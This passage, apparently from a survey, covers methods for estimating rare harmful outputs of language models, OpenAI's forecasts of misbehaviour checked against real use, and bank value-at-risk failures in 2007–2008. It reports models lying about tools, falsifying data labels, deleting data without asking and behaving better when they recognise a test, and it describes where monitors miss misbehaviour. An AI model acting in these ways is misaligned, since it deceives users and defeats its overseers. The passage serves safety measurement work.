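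The number of samples also affects which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but the order had reversed by 1,000 samples per request.

### A less safe version of the same model

Drawing 10,000 responses to every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. Their proposal distribution is the same model with its internal activations shifted so that it refuses less often. Harmful responses stay rare if the shift is too weak, but if it is too strong, the altered model writes harmful responses in ways the original hardly ever would, and the importance weights vary greatly.

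Two adjustments keep the altered model close to the original. One mixes the two models' probabilities at every word. The other has the altered model write only the opening of a response and the original write the rest. After the opening, both models give each word the same probability, so those words don't change the importance weight. Suppose the original model would begin a response with a certain compliant opening 2 times in 100,000, and the altered model does so 2 times in 10. The weight is 0.0001, however long the response. If half the responses with that opening are harmful, they contribute 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.0001, or 1 in 100,000, to the estimate.

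The tester must choose the strength of the shift, the mixing share and the point of the switch. Angell and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to choose all three on a tenth of the requests, then used the same settings for every request.

The estimates generally agreed with the brute-force ones and required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. At that probability, a tester who drew 500 plain samples would see no harmful response about 95% of the time.

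The method also worked on harmless queries. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions to test for sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and 20 to test for hallucination (inventing facts). On two models, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer. The questions had to be leading because ordinary questions cause either fault too rarely for 10,000 samples to check the estimates.

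### Limits of the brute-force check

With 10,000 samples, the smallest nonzero brute-force estimate is 1 in 10,000, from a single harmful response. Even with ten harmful responses, the estimate of 1 in 1,000 has a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in 1,000.

Angell and colleagues excluded from the comparison every request with no harmful response among its 10,000 plain samples. Going by the counts in the table, that removes about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B. The comparison therefore misses any large overestimates for these requests. If importance sampling put a request's probability at 1 in 100 and none of its 10,000 plain samples was harmful, the estimate would clearly be wrong, but the request would be excluded. The exclusion can also make the method look worse than it is. A request with a true probability of 1 in 100,000 has about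 a 10% chance of producing a harmful response and staying in the comparison, and its brute-force estimate is then at least ten times too high.

Some of the estimates are far too low for 10,000 samples to confirm. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was 5 × 10⁻¹². A run of 10,000 harmless responses is consistent with that estimate, but also with any probability up to 3 in 10,000, which is nearly eight orders of magnitude higher.

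The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² implies that the original model would almost never write the harmful responses in the sample. It could also be this small because the sample missed more likely ways of producing a harmful response, so it is safer to treat it as something like a lower bound.

### Small changes of wording

Angell and colleagues tested the effect of wording by comparing each request with the 25 paraphrases of it that they had used in their forecast for unseen queries. xAI's Grok-3 wrote the paraphrases without trying to make the requests more effective, and refused to paraphrase four of the 313. For the request that Phi-4 answered harmfully with an estimated probability of 5 × 10⁻¹², the worst paraphrase had a probability of 1.5 in 1,000. For another request, paraphrasing raised Llama-3.1-8B's probability of answering harmfully from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

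The lower figure is doubtful, so the size of the first jump is too, but plain sampling confirms the jump's direction. The table shows how many of 100 requests produced at least one harmful response within 100 plain samples.

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These are the worst of 25 paraphrases, so a typical paraphrase has a smaller effect. But anyone who wants the information can easily try 25 wordings, so a low elicitation probability for the benchmark's wording doesn't show that the request is safe. A tester needs estimates for many wordings before forecasting risk on unseen queries.

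### Hard-to-read stories

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless behaviour much further into the tail. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes stories for young children, continues a fixed opening with text that is hard to read. They scored the text with a standard readability index calculated from word and sentence lengths.

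Dorman and colleagues used *transition path sampling*, which cuts a story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. A rule then accepts or rejects the new version, favouring text with a more extreme score. Over many rewrites, the stories come to follow the model's own distribution, tilted by a known amount towards extreme scores. They used ten strengths of tilt, then combined the samples to recover the untilted probabilities.

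*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* reports in its lay summary that 8 million generations reached stories with properties estimated to occur once in a hundred trillion samples. The comparison set of 4.2 million plain samples can check estimates only down to about one in a million. For rarer properties, Dorman and colleagues compared their results with those from chains half as long. Some estimates in the far tail changed by nearly their own size, so the team considers those estimates likely to be right only to the order of magnitude. Running longer chains can reveal that a result hasn't settled, but it may still miss a kind of story that no chain has reached.

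Anyone who saw only the scores would have misunderstood the failure, because many of the extreme stories were nonsense rather than sophisticated prose. For example, one character's name repeated a single syllable dozens of times. The model gave this text a high probability, although nothing like it appears in children's stories.

### Events with known probabilities

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests estimates in the far tail on events whose probabilities can be established independently. Most of its 319 events are the appearance of a particular token in a continuation of 10 to 50 tokens. At each step of a sampled continuation, the model gives the probability that the token comes next. The sum of these probabilities until the token first appears or the continuation ends is an unbiased estimate of the chance that the token appears at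 all. Every ordinary sample therefore gives information about every token in the vocabulary, including those that don't appear in it. For the rarest events, with probabilities near one in a billion, the reference values had standard errors of about 1%.

*Iterative unalignment* retrains a copy of the model to use as its proposal distribution. Each training step raises a signal related to the event, here the target token's average log-probability, and penalizes changes from the original model's next-token probabilities. The penalty gets stronger when the effective sample size falls below a target.

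Yang and colleagues then made repeated estimates from 128 samples each. For a typical event among 60 with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 95% of estimates were off by no more than a factor of about 15. They also calculated how much computing was needed to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten. Across 80 test cases in the same probability range, plain sampling needed a median of 5,670 times as much computing as the method did, even with training included in the method's total.

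That saving comes from much rarer events than the 10- to 20-fold saving that Angell and colleagues report, and plain sampling needs far more computing for rarer events, so the two aren't comparable. For common events, the training uses more computing than it saves. In one test, three words had to appear in order, which happened about 2.6 times in 1,000. Iterative unalignment used about 60 times as much computing as plain sampling there, but 35 times less for the rarest three-word sequence, which appeared about once in 800,000.

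Yang and colleagues point out that Angell and colleagues need harmful responses to tune their proposal, and finding those is itself a rare-event problem. Iterative unalignment avoids this only if some other signal can guide it towards the event. This is easy when the event is a single token, because the token's probability is available at every step even if it never appears. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of the delete command, since the failure can't happen without it. They haven't tested this on a real agent, and a signal that favours only some routes to the failure would make the estimate too low.

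The method was also less efficient on the larger of the two models, though both are very small by current standards. For events of similar rarity, it needed about 350 samples on GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and about 1,400 on Gemma-2 (2.6 billion).

Yang and colleagues tried transition path sampling on the same kind of event. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare tokens but found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, even with more compute than iterative unalignment used. The method's earlier success with readability may therefore not carry over to events that either happen or don't.

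### Copying promising partial responses

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample every word from the original model instead of a proposal distribution. At intervals, their program pauses generation and sorts the partial responses into groups. It then copies some responses and drops others so that each group has about the same number. The resulting responses in each group share the group's total weight equally.

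Suppose there are 100 partial responses, each with a weight of 0.01, and two look promising. If 50 copies replace those two, the copies share their combined weight of 0.02, or 0.0004 each. If five of the copies end in the target behaviour and no other response does, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased however the program forms the groups, but with random groups the estimate was zero in 91% of runs. The grader's score carries little information about a response that has barely begun, and the best results came from grouping early text by the model's internal activations and later text by that score.

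One test estimated the probability that a small model would write a toxic story, which was about 1.2 in 100,000. Each run used 14,336 samples, with which plain sampling would find no toxic stories about 84% of the time. The best weighted ensemble gave an estimate of zero in only 3% of runs, compared with 11% for the method of Angell and colleagues and 12.5% for the twisted sequential Monte Carlo of Zhao and colleagues. But the ensemble's estimates varied so much between runs that it needed only about half as many samples as plain sampling to reach a given variance, a modest saving. The other two methods needed more samples than plain sampling. Liu and colleagues also report how close each method's average came to the reference value, but that value is based on only 13 toxic stories.

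A second test used StrongREJECT requests and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the error in the average of five runs of 1,024 samples each. The last column, calculated here for comparison, shows the typical error of plain sampling with the same number of samples, accounting for random error in the reference value.

| Type of request | Reference probability | Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Angell and colleagues | Weighted ensemble | Plain sampling, expected |
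|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.6% | 54% | 31% | 14% | 11% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.8% | 79% | 44% | 16% | 9% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 100% | 129% | 26% | 34% |

The weighted ensemble performed better than both alternatives, but plain sampling would probably have done about as well. These events are too common to show how well the methods work on rare ones.

In the third row, twisted sequential Monte Carlo found no harmful responses. The method has to learn which partial responses are promising, and Yang and colleagues note that this depends on having examples of the behaviour. Zhao and colleagues provide an upper bound on the logarithm of the probability, which can be used to check an estimate. The bound requires one exact sample from the model's harmful responses, and for a one-in-a-billion behaviour, plain sampling would take around a billion draws to produce one.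 In August 2026, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng proposed an adaptive multilevel version of the method in *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*. The figures above are for the original version.

The weighted ensemble had its clearest advantage when Liu and colleagues changed the definition of the target behaviour after sampling. They lowered the toxicity threshold for a story, which raised the true probability from about 4 to 29 in 100,000, and rescored the existing samples. Both proposal-based methods then gave estimates about 60% too low, because their proposals had concentrated on the most toxic stories. The weighted ensembles that used internal activations stayed within about 2% of the true probability. Developers often revise what they count as harmful, and a method that can reuse old samples would let them avoid a new round of testing.

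### Extrapolating from blended models

In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the next-word scores of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version that seldom refuses. The original model's share of the blend, α, ranges from 0 to 1. They measure how often the blend complies with a request at values of α where compliance is fairly common, then extrapolate to α = 1 to estimate how often the original model complies.

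The extrapolation relies on the observation that, below a compliance rate of 50%, the logarithm of the rate falls roughly linearly as α rises. If a blend complies 10% of the time at α = 0.6 and 1% of the time at α = 0.7, extending the line gives an estimated rate of 1 in 100,000 at α = 1. This pattern has no theoretical guarantee, and Pernice and Aranguri warn that it may not hold in other settings.

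One experiment tested the extrapolation method on harmful requests that had drawn no compliance in 100 samples. The task was to separate requests that drew at least one compliant response in 100,000 samples from those that drew none. The method did this as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples.

That result, however, measures only how well the method ranks requests. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen request from the riskier group gets a higher estimate than one from the safer group, so it would be the same if every estimate were 100 times too high. The method could help a tester decide which requests to sample more, but AUROC doesn't show whether the estimated probabilities are accurate.

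Pernice and Aranguri also report beating importance sampling, but the version they tested drew every response from the fully altered model. It left out the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues use to control the weights, so the comparison provides little evidence about the tuned method.

### Closed models, long reasoning and agents

Iterative unalignment and the method of Angell and colleagues both need access to a model's parameters, and blending needs the next-word scores of two versions of the model. Developers have this access to their own models, but outside testers of closed models don't.

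As Dorman and colleagues emphasize, transition path sampling needs only completed text. The service must, however, let a tester keep the start of a reply and request a new ending. A weighted ensemble can also run without internal activations if it groups by the grader's score alone. In the StrongREJECT test, this raised its errors from 14% to 32%, from 16% to 46%, and from 26% to 61%. RareTrap, the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, also uses only replies, but it varies the query and so measures a different probability.

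Long outputs are a problem even for developers. An importance weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models accumulate. Suppose the logarithm of each ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical difference of about 10% per token. A usable estimate then requires about 12 harmful draws for 500-token responses, 22,000 for 2,000-token responses and 70 billion for 5,000-token responses, according to the e^L rule from the theory of importance sampling.

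Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens before they answer. Even if the grader looks only at the answer, the weight has to include the reasoning, because computing the probability of the answer alone would require summing the probabilities of every chain of reasoning that could lead to it. Switching to the original model early keeps the product short, but this helps only if the opening largely determines the outcome. If an agent goes wrong at its fortieth step, an altered model may be needed for most of the steps before it.

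Iterative unalignment still performed well as outputs grew from 10 to 50 tokens, possibly because its penalty applies at every token, but 50 tokens is only a sentence or two. Weighted ensembles avoid the product of ratios, but they need a signal of which unfinished tasks are likely to go wrong. Blending also avoids this product, and Pernice and Aranguri suggest applying it to whole conversations, though they tested it only on single requests.

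For conversations, Angell and colleagues propose adding a simulated user who responds to each of the model's replies. The same simulator writes the user's messages whichever model is answering, so the probabilities of those messages cancel and the weight depends only on the model's turns. They give the formula but ran no experiment with it. The estimate would depend on how the simulated user behaves. If real users keep asking after a refusal and the simulated user gives up, the estimate will leave out failures that happen only after repeated requests, however many conversations the tester samples.

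## Predicted misbehaviour rates checked against real use

OpenAI's *deployment simulation* reuses messages from real users instead of simulating a user. Williams and colleagues take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have an unreleased model write the next reply. A second language model, the grader, checks the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. The share of replies flagged is the predicted rate of misbehaviour. After release, the same grader checks the new model's real replies to measure how accurate the prediction was.

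The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, revised them afterwards when it improved the simulation, and only then looked at the outcomes. The revised forecasts came too late to inform the release decision.

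### Accuracy of the forecasts

Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours in three releases), predicted and observed rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction 84% of the time.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, but reusing GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives about 0.87. The table shows some of the rates per 100,000 replies.

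| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate stays the same. It did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but not overall, on a score that penalizes forecasts for giving the observed counts a low probability. The simulation would have done slightly better overall if the behaviour of fabricating facts had been excluded.

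The simulation predicted new rates better than the old rates did for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts are most useful for such behaviours, although nobody knows beforehand which ones they will be. The rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. However, it underestimated the rates for eight of 11 categories of disallowed content, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

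The largest forecast error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, the team had GPT-5.4 answer openings from its own real conversations. The simulated replies did not reproduce the real rates, as a perfect simulation would have, and this mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the software that serves users, and say they have since fixed this.

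Changes in what users asked mattered less. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But these were successive models doing similar jobs, and the team warns against assuming the same accuracy when a model gains a major new ability.

### Later forecasts and other data

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April on the day of the model's release, forecast that about 56 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. Three months later, the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) said that OpenAI couldn't fairly check the April forecasts because it had changed the simulation too much. The new harassment forecast was 8.6 in 100,000. OpenAI's comparison of the two models found no significant change in harassment, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in method. A developer that wants to check a forecast has to keep the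 old measuring procedure until the outcome is known.

The July card reports how closely a simulation of GPT-5.5 matched GPT-5.5's real rates. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but it isn't a forecast, because the model and its users' messages were already known.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they change files and contact other systems. OpenAI has another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the original code. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family, the simulation predicted an increase in actions that users would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Monitoring of use by OpenAI's own staff then showed increases of similar size. This is encouraging, but some of the conversation openings came from a near-final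 version of the same model. The simulation also regenerates only the last turn of a task. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI argued that evaluations should match real tasks in length as well as in kind.

Outside researchers don't have private conversations to replay, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and compared the predicted misbehaviour rates with OpenAI's real ones. For 95% of the predictions, the error was less than a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for agent-related behaviours than for the others, as one might expect, since WildChat is mostly short chats.

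Other developers have published related work, but it doesn't compare forecasts with outcomes. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic replayed coding transcripts to compare Claude Mythos Preview with an earlier model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model called Beam mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real traffic.

### A rate in tests and a rate in use

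OpenAI's older safety tests use difficult prompts from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.4 failed 21% of the harassment prompts and 6.7% of the sexual content prompts. In real use, sexual content failures were more common than harassment failures, at 110 and 63 per 100,000 replies. The model passed every test on non-violent wrongdoing, but the grader flagged 11.4 per 100,000 real replies in that category.

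A fixed conversion factor therefore can't turn these test scores into misbehaviour rates in real use. Williams and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each behaviour, using the three previous models. For non-violent wrongdoing, the curve predicted 0.7 per 100,000, while the simulation predicted 12.0.

Difficult test prompts make the measured misbehaviour rate too high, but a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the rate too low. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

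| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| The model's reasoning discusses how people oversee or grade it | 0.8–76% | 0.12% |
| The model's reasoning says that it is in an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The copy often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, close to the rate for real conversations.

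A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one unprompted or act differently. The evidence that test awareness changes behaviour is mixed. OpenAI says that awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which adding or removing test-aware reasoning changed how often a model acted covertly, and another in which it had at most small effects on the answers of open models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Changing the framing of harmful requests had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons, and raised compliance by as much as 30 percentage points.

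Where awareness of being tested does change behaviour, it can badly distort an estimate of a small probability. Suppose a model misbehaves once in 10,000 replies normally but once in a million when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99% of test queries and mistakes 5% of real ones for tests, its failure rate is about 2 in a million in testing and 95 in a million in use. Importance sampling could measure the testing rate very precisely, but as an estimate of the rate in use, the result would be too low by a factor of nearly 50. The same problem applies to forecasts like those of Jones and colleagues, and to any other method that starts from artificial queries.

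OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside testing organization, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. Statistically, that is a fairly precise estimate of 0.17%. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour weren't substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

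Models can still recognise a test when it replays real tasks. OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, although that traffic came from several models. The gap in severe flags remained when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model had voiced a suspicion, but this check couldn't exclude tasks in which a model had a suspicion and didn't voice it.

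### Failures too rare to replay

A simulation can only find failures that occur on the conversations it replays. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations for new kinds of misalignment and found none. If the audit catches any new kind that appears at least ten times, and there are no more than ten new kinds, then we can be 95% confident that no new kind occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 conversations.

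Catastrophic failures may be much rarer. In the team's example, a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million.

For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest *stratified sampling*: dividing conversations into groups, replaying more from the riskier groups, and weighting each group's results by its share of real traffic. The weights correct for the uneven sampling, as in importance sampling. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a tool that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to find conversations worth evaluating, which might help with choosing the groups.

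Suppose a model fails in one conversation in 10 million, and a classifier marks one conversation in 1,000 as risky. If the risky conversations contain 90% of the failures, about 1 in 11,000 of them fails, so replaying 500,000 of them should produce about 45 failures. Dividing 45 by 500,000 and then by 1,000 gives an estimate of 0.9 in 10 million, close to the true rate.

The estimate is least certain for the 99.9% of traffic that the classifier doesn't flag. If the team also replays 500,000 of those conversations and finds no failures, the rule of three still puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 6 in a million, which is 60 times the rate the team was trying to measure. The estimate therefore depends on the classifier catching nearly all the dangerous conversations. Even with a perfect classifier, replaying old conversations won't reveal failures that depend on a new ability if none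 of those conversations gives the model a reason to use it.

### False alarms and missed cases

Graders also make mistakes, and these matter more as the behaviour gets rarer. Suppose one reply in a million is harmful, and the grader catches every harmful reply but also flags one harmless reply in 10,000. Among a million replies, it will flag one true case and about 100 false ones, so the measured rate will be about 100 times too high.

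False alarms can also hide a real change. If a new model gives harmful replies ten times as often, the expected number of flags rises only from 101 to 110, which is within the usual variation of about ten. Subtracting the false alarms requires knowing their rate very precisely, because an error of 1% in that rate is as large as the true rate of harm. Measuring it even to within 1% would take about 100 million replies known to be harmless.

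OpenAI's monitor for coding agents reserves its highest severity level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. According to the Astra card, every flag at that level has been a false alarm, except those from synthetic tests. OpenAI also suspected that removing personal details from conversations had caused false alarms for fabricated facts in the GPT-5.5 forecasts. It warns that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviours in general.

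Comparing forecasts with outcomes doesn't expose these errors, because the same grader produces both numbers. If nearly all its flags were false, and it made the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast could match the outcome perfectly and still be almost useless for estimating real harm.

People can remove many false alarms by reading the flagged replies, which is feasible for 101 flags in a million. To find cases the grader missed, they must also read replies it didn't flag. The coding monitor described in the GPT-5.5 card was tested on 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled severe, and it rated them severe 97.6% of the time. OpenAI then simulated new kinds of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from the monitor's instructions. The monitor still gave most of the severe cases a lower-level flag, but it rated fewer than half as severe, the level at which people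 mainly review transcripts.

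## Bank market-risk and credit models in the crisis of 2007–2008

Banks were checking forecasts of rare losses against real outcomes long before OpenAI tried anything similar. Every trading day, a large bank uses a model to estimate how much it could lose if market prices move against it, then compares the estimate with the next day's result. The crisis that began in mid-2007 was the hardest test these forecasts had faced.

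### Value at risk

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the loss a portfolio should exceed with only a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $23 million, it should lose more than that on one trading day in 100. *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by a Bank of England director, traces the measure to the stock market crash of October 1987. JP Morgan's chairman wanted a report at 4:15 each afternoon on how much the bank could lose if the next day went badly. By the late 1990s, regulators were building VaR into their rules.

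The simplest way to calculate VaR assumes that daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution. Only 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so a portfolio whose daily gains and losses have a standard deviation of $10 million has a 99% VaR of about $23 million. The other common method, *historical simulation*, applies the price changes of each recent day to the bank's current portfolio and ranks the results. With 250 days of data, the 99% VaR is roughly the third-largest loss. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, but it can't produce a loss larger than the largest one in the period it covers. That period was often only about 12 months, according to *The Turner Review* (2009), the British financial regulator's report on the crisis.

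A correct 99% model should produce two or three *exceptions* (days with a loss greater than VaR) in a year of 250 trading days. Under the Basel Committee's international rules, up to four exceptions in a year carry no penalty. Five or more raise the capital the bank must hold against trading losses, and ten or more raise it by a third. If exceptions are independent, a correct model has about an 11% chance of reaching five in a year and about a 1 in 4,000 chance of reaching ten.

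### Exceptions at the large banks

*VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, in the trade magazine *Risk*, lists the exceptions that five banks reported for the third quarter of 2007. The expected numbers in the table assume 64 trading days.

| Bank | VaR level | Expected exceptions | Reported exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 0.6 | 16 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 0.6 | 7 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 3.2 | 10 |
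| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 3.2 | 5 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3.2 | 3 |

If UBS's model had been correct and exceptions had been independent from day to day, the chance of 16 or more would have been about 3 in a billion billion. Goldman's five exceptions could easily have occurred by chance, and Lehman's three were almost exactly the number its model implied. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had significantly underestimated its losses, and Credit Suisse planned to assume stronger correlations between assets.

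UBS's earlier record should also have raised doubts. Before these exceptions, it had reported none since 1998. A correct model would have produced about 20 in that time, and the chance of it producing none was around one in 2 billion. Part of the explanation may be that daily trading revenue can include fees, which offset losses. Whatever the reason, the long run without exceptions showed that the VaR figures did not measure what they were supposed to, and it gave no assurance about the next bad quarter.

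Tran and Tran, in *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis*, found the same pattern at seven large international banks. The banks systematically overstated VaR before and after the crisis. During it, some still overstated VaR, while others had too many exceptions, which were clustered. Campbell, in *The risk of value-at-risk*, reports that VaR rose sharply at the leading banks in 2008, but exceptions still soared.

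The number of exceptions was also a poor guide to which banks were in danger. Lehman, which had the best match in the table, went bankrupt a year later. *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in *Risk*, concludes that exceptions can't be used to predict bank failures. A count of the days when losses exceeded a threshold doesn't show how large those losses were, and it covers only the positions and kinds of loss that the bank includes in the comparison.

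### Moves of 25 standard deviations

In August 2007, Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since the start of the year. David Viniar, the bank's chief financial officer, told the *Financial Times* that Goldman had been seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often large daily losses should occur under a normal distribution. A loss of 5 standard deviations should occur about once in 14,000 years, one of 8 less than once in the history of the universe, and one of 25 about once in 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. One commentator took 25-standard-deviation events to happen once in 100,000 years, but a daily loss that rare would be only about 5.4 standard deviations.

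Because the 25-standard-deviation moves did happen, the calculation is evidence against the model. Its standard deviation may have been too small because it was estimated from calm months. But even if the true figure was five times as large, these were still 5-standard-deviation moves, which should almost never occur. The true figure would have to be ten times as large for a normal distribution to produce such a move once every 161 trading days on average.

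The other possibility is that the models assumed the wrong shape for the tail. Nassim Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) discusses the 1998 collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which two of its partners blamed on a "10 sigma" event. A normal distribution gives such an event a probability of about 1 in 10²³. A power-law distribution, Student's t with a tail exponent of 2, gives a move of 10 times its scale parameter a probability of 1 in 203. If someone had initially given this power law a probability of 1 in 10 billion and the normal distribution the rest, then after a single such event Bayes' rule would put the odds at about 65 billion to one in favour of the power law.

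Dowd and colleagues had dismissed heavy tails as an excuse, arguing that moving the decimal point by 100 places would make no practical difference. They were right about Goldman's competence, but their arithmetic was wrong. Under the same power law, a move of 25 times the scale has a probability of about 1 in 1,250, or once in five years of trading. That tail is probably too heavy for ordinary shares, since its exponent of 2 corresponds to ξ = 0.5, whereas Coles estimated 0.288 for the Dow Jones index. Even so, changing only the assumed tail can raise the probability of an extreme move from practically zero to a level a bank should plan for. Neither calculation includes volatility clustering, which is also needed to explain several such days in a row.

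### Positions that UBS left out of its risk reports

UBS lost more than most of its competitors, mainly because of a position that barely showed up in its VaR reports. The Swiss regulator made the bank investigate itself, and UBS published a summary for its shareholders in April 2008. *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, a press account of that summary, gives write-downs on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) of $18.7 billion in 2007 and $19 billion in the first quarter of 2008. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) confirmed the bank's findings and put the total by mid-2008 at about $42.8 billion.

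About half of that, $21.7 billion, came from *collateralised debt obligations* (CDOs). A CDO collects payments from a pool of loans or bonds and distributes them to investors in layers, called *tranches*. Losses fall on the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only when those below it are wiped out. UBS created CDOs, sold the lower tranches and kept many of the highest ones, known as super senior. These paid little interest, so few outsiders wanted them. UBS held about $50 billion of them by the start of the crisis and wrote off more than 40%.

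The tranches had AAA ratings, the highest available, and UBS had hedged many of them, so it treated them as adding nothing to VaR. Key risk reports showed only net positions, so a position counted as hedged was left out of the totals given to senior managers, even when the hedge covered losses only up to 2–4% of the position's value. On a $50 billion holding, such a hedge would have paid at most $2 billion. Most business lines had no limit on the face value of these positions, though such a limit would have capped exposure even if the risk model was wrong.

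UBS also ran stress tests, which estimate losses in an imagined crisis, but it based them on historical statistics and had rejected harsher assumptions as unrealistic. A one-day VaR gives little information about the possible losses on a position that takes a year to sell, but UBS's traders believed they could sell the super senior tranches at short notice. A separate unit held other AAA securities as part of the bank's liquid reserves and assumed it could sell them within a month at an acceptable price. It then had to write down $1.99 billion on them.

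In this case, a heavier tail in the VaR model would have changed very little, because the modeled distribution can't include losses on a position the bank left out of the calculation.

### One number for the chance of joint default

Whether the top tranche of a CDO is safe depends mostly on how likely the loans are to default together. The standard tool was the *Gaussian copula*, which the actuary David Li applied to credit in 2000. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Donnelly and Embrechts (2010), in *The Devil Is in the Tails*, describe the version most used in practice. Each borrower i has a financial condition

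Zᵢ = √ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × εᵢ

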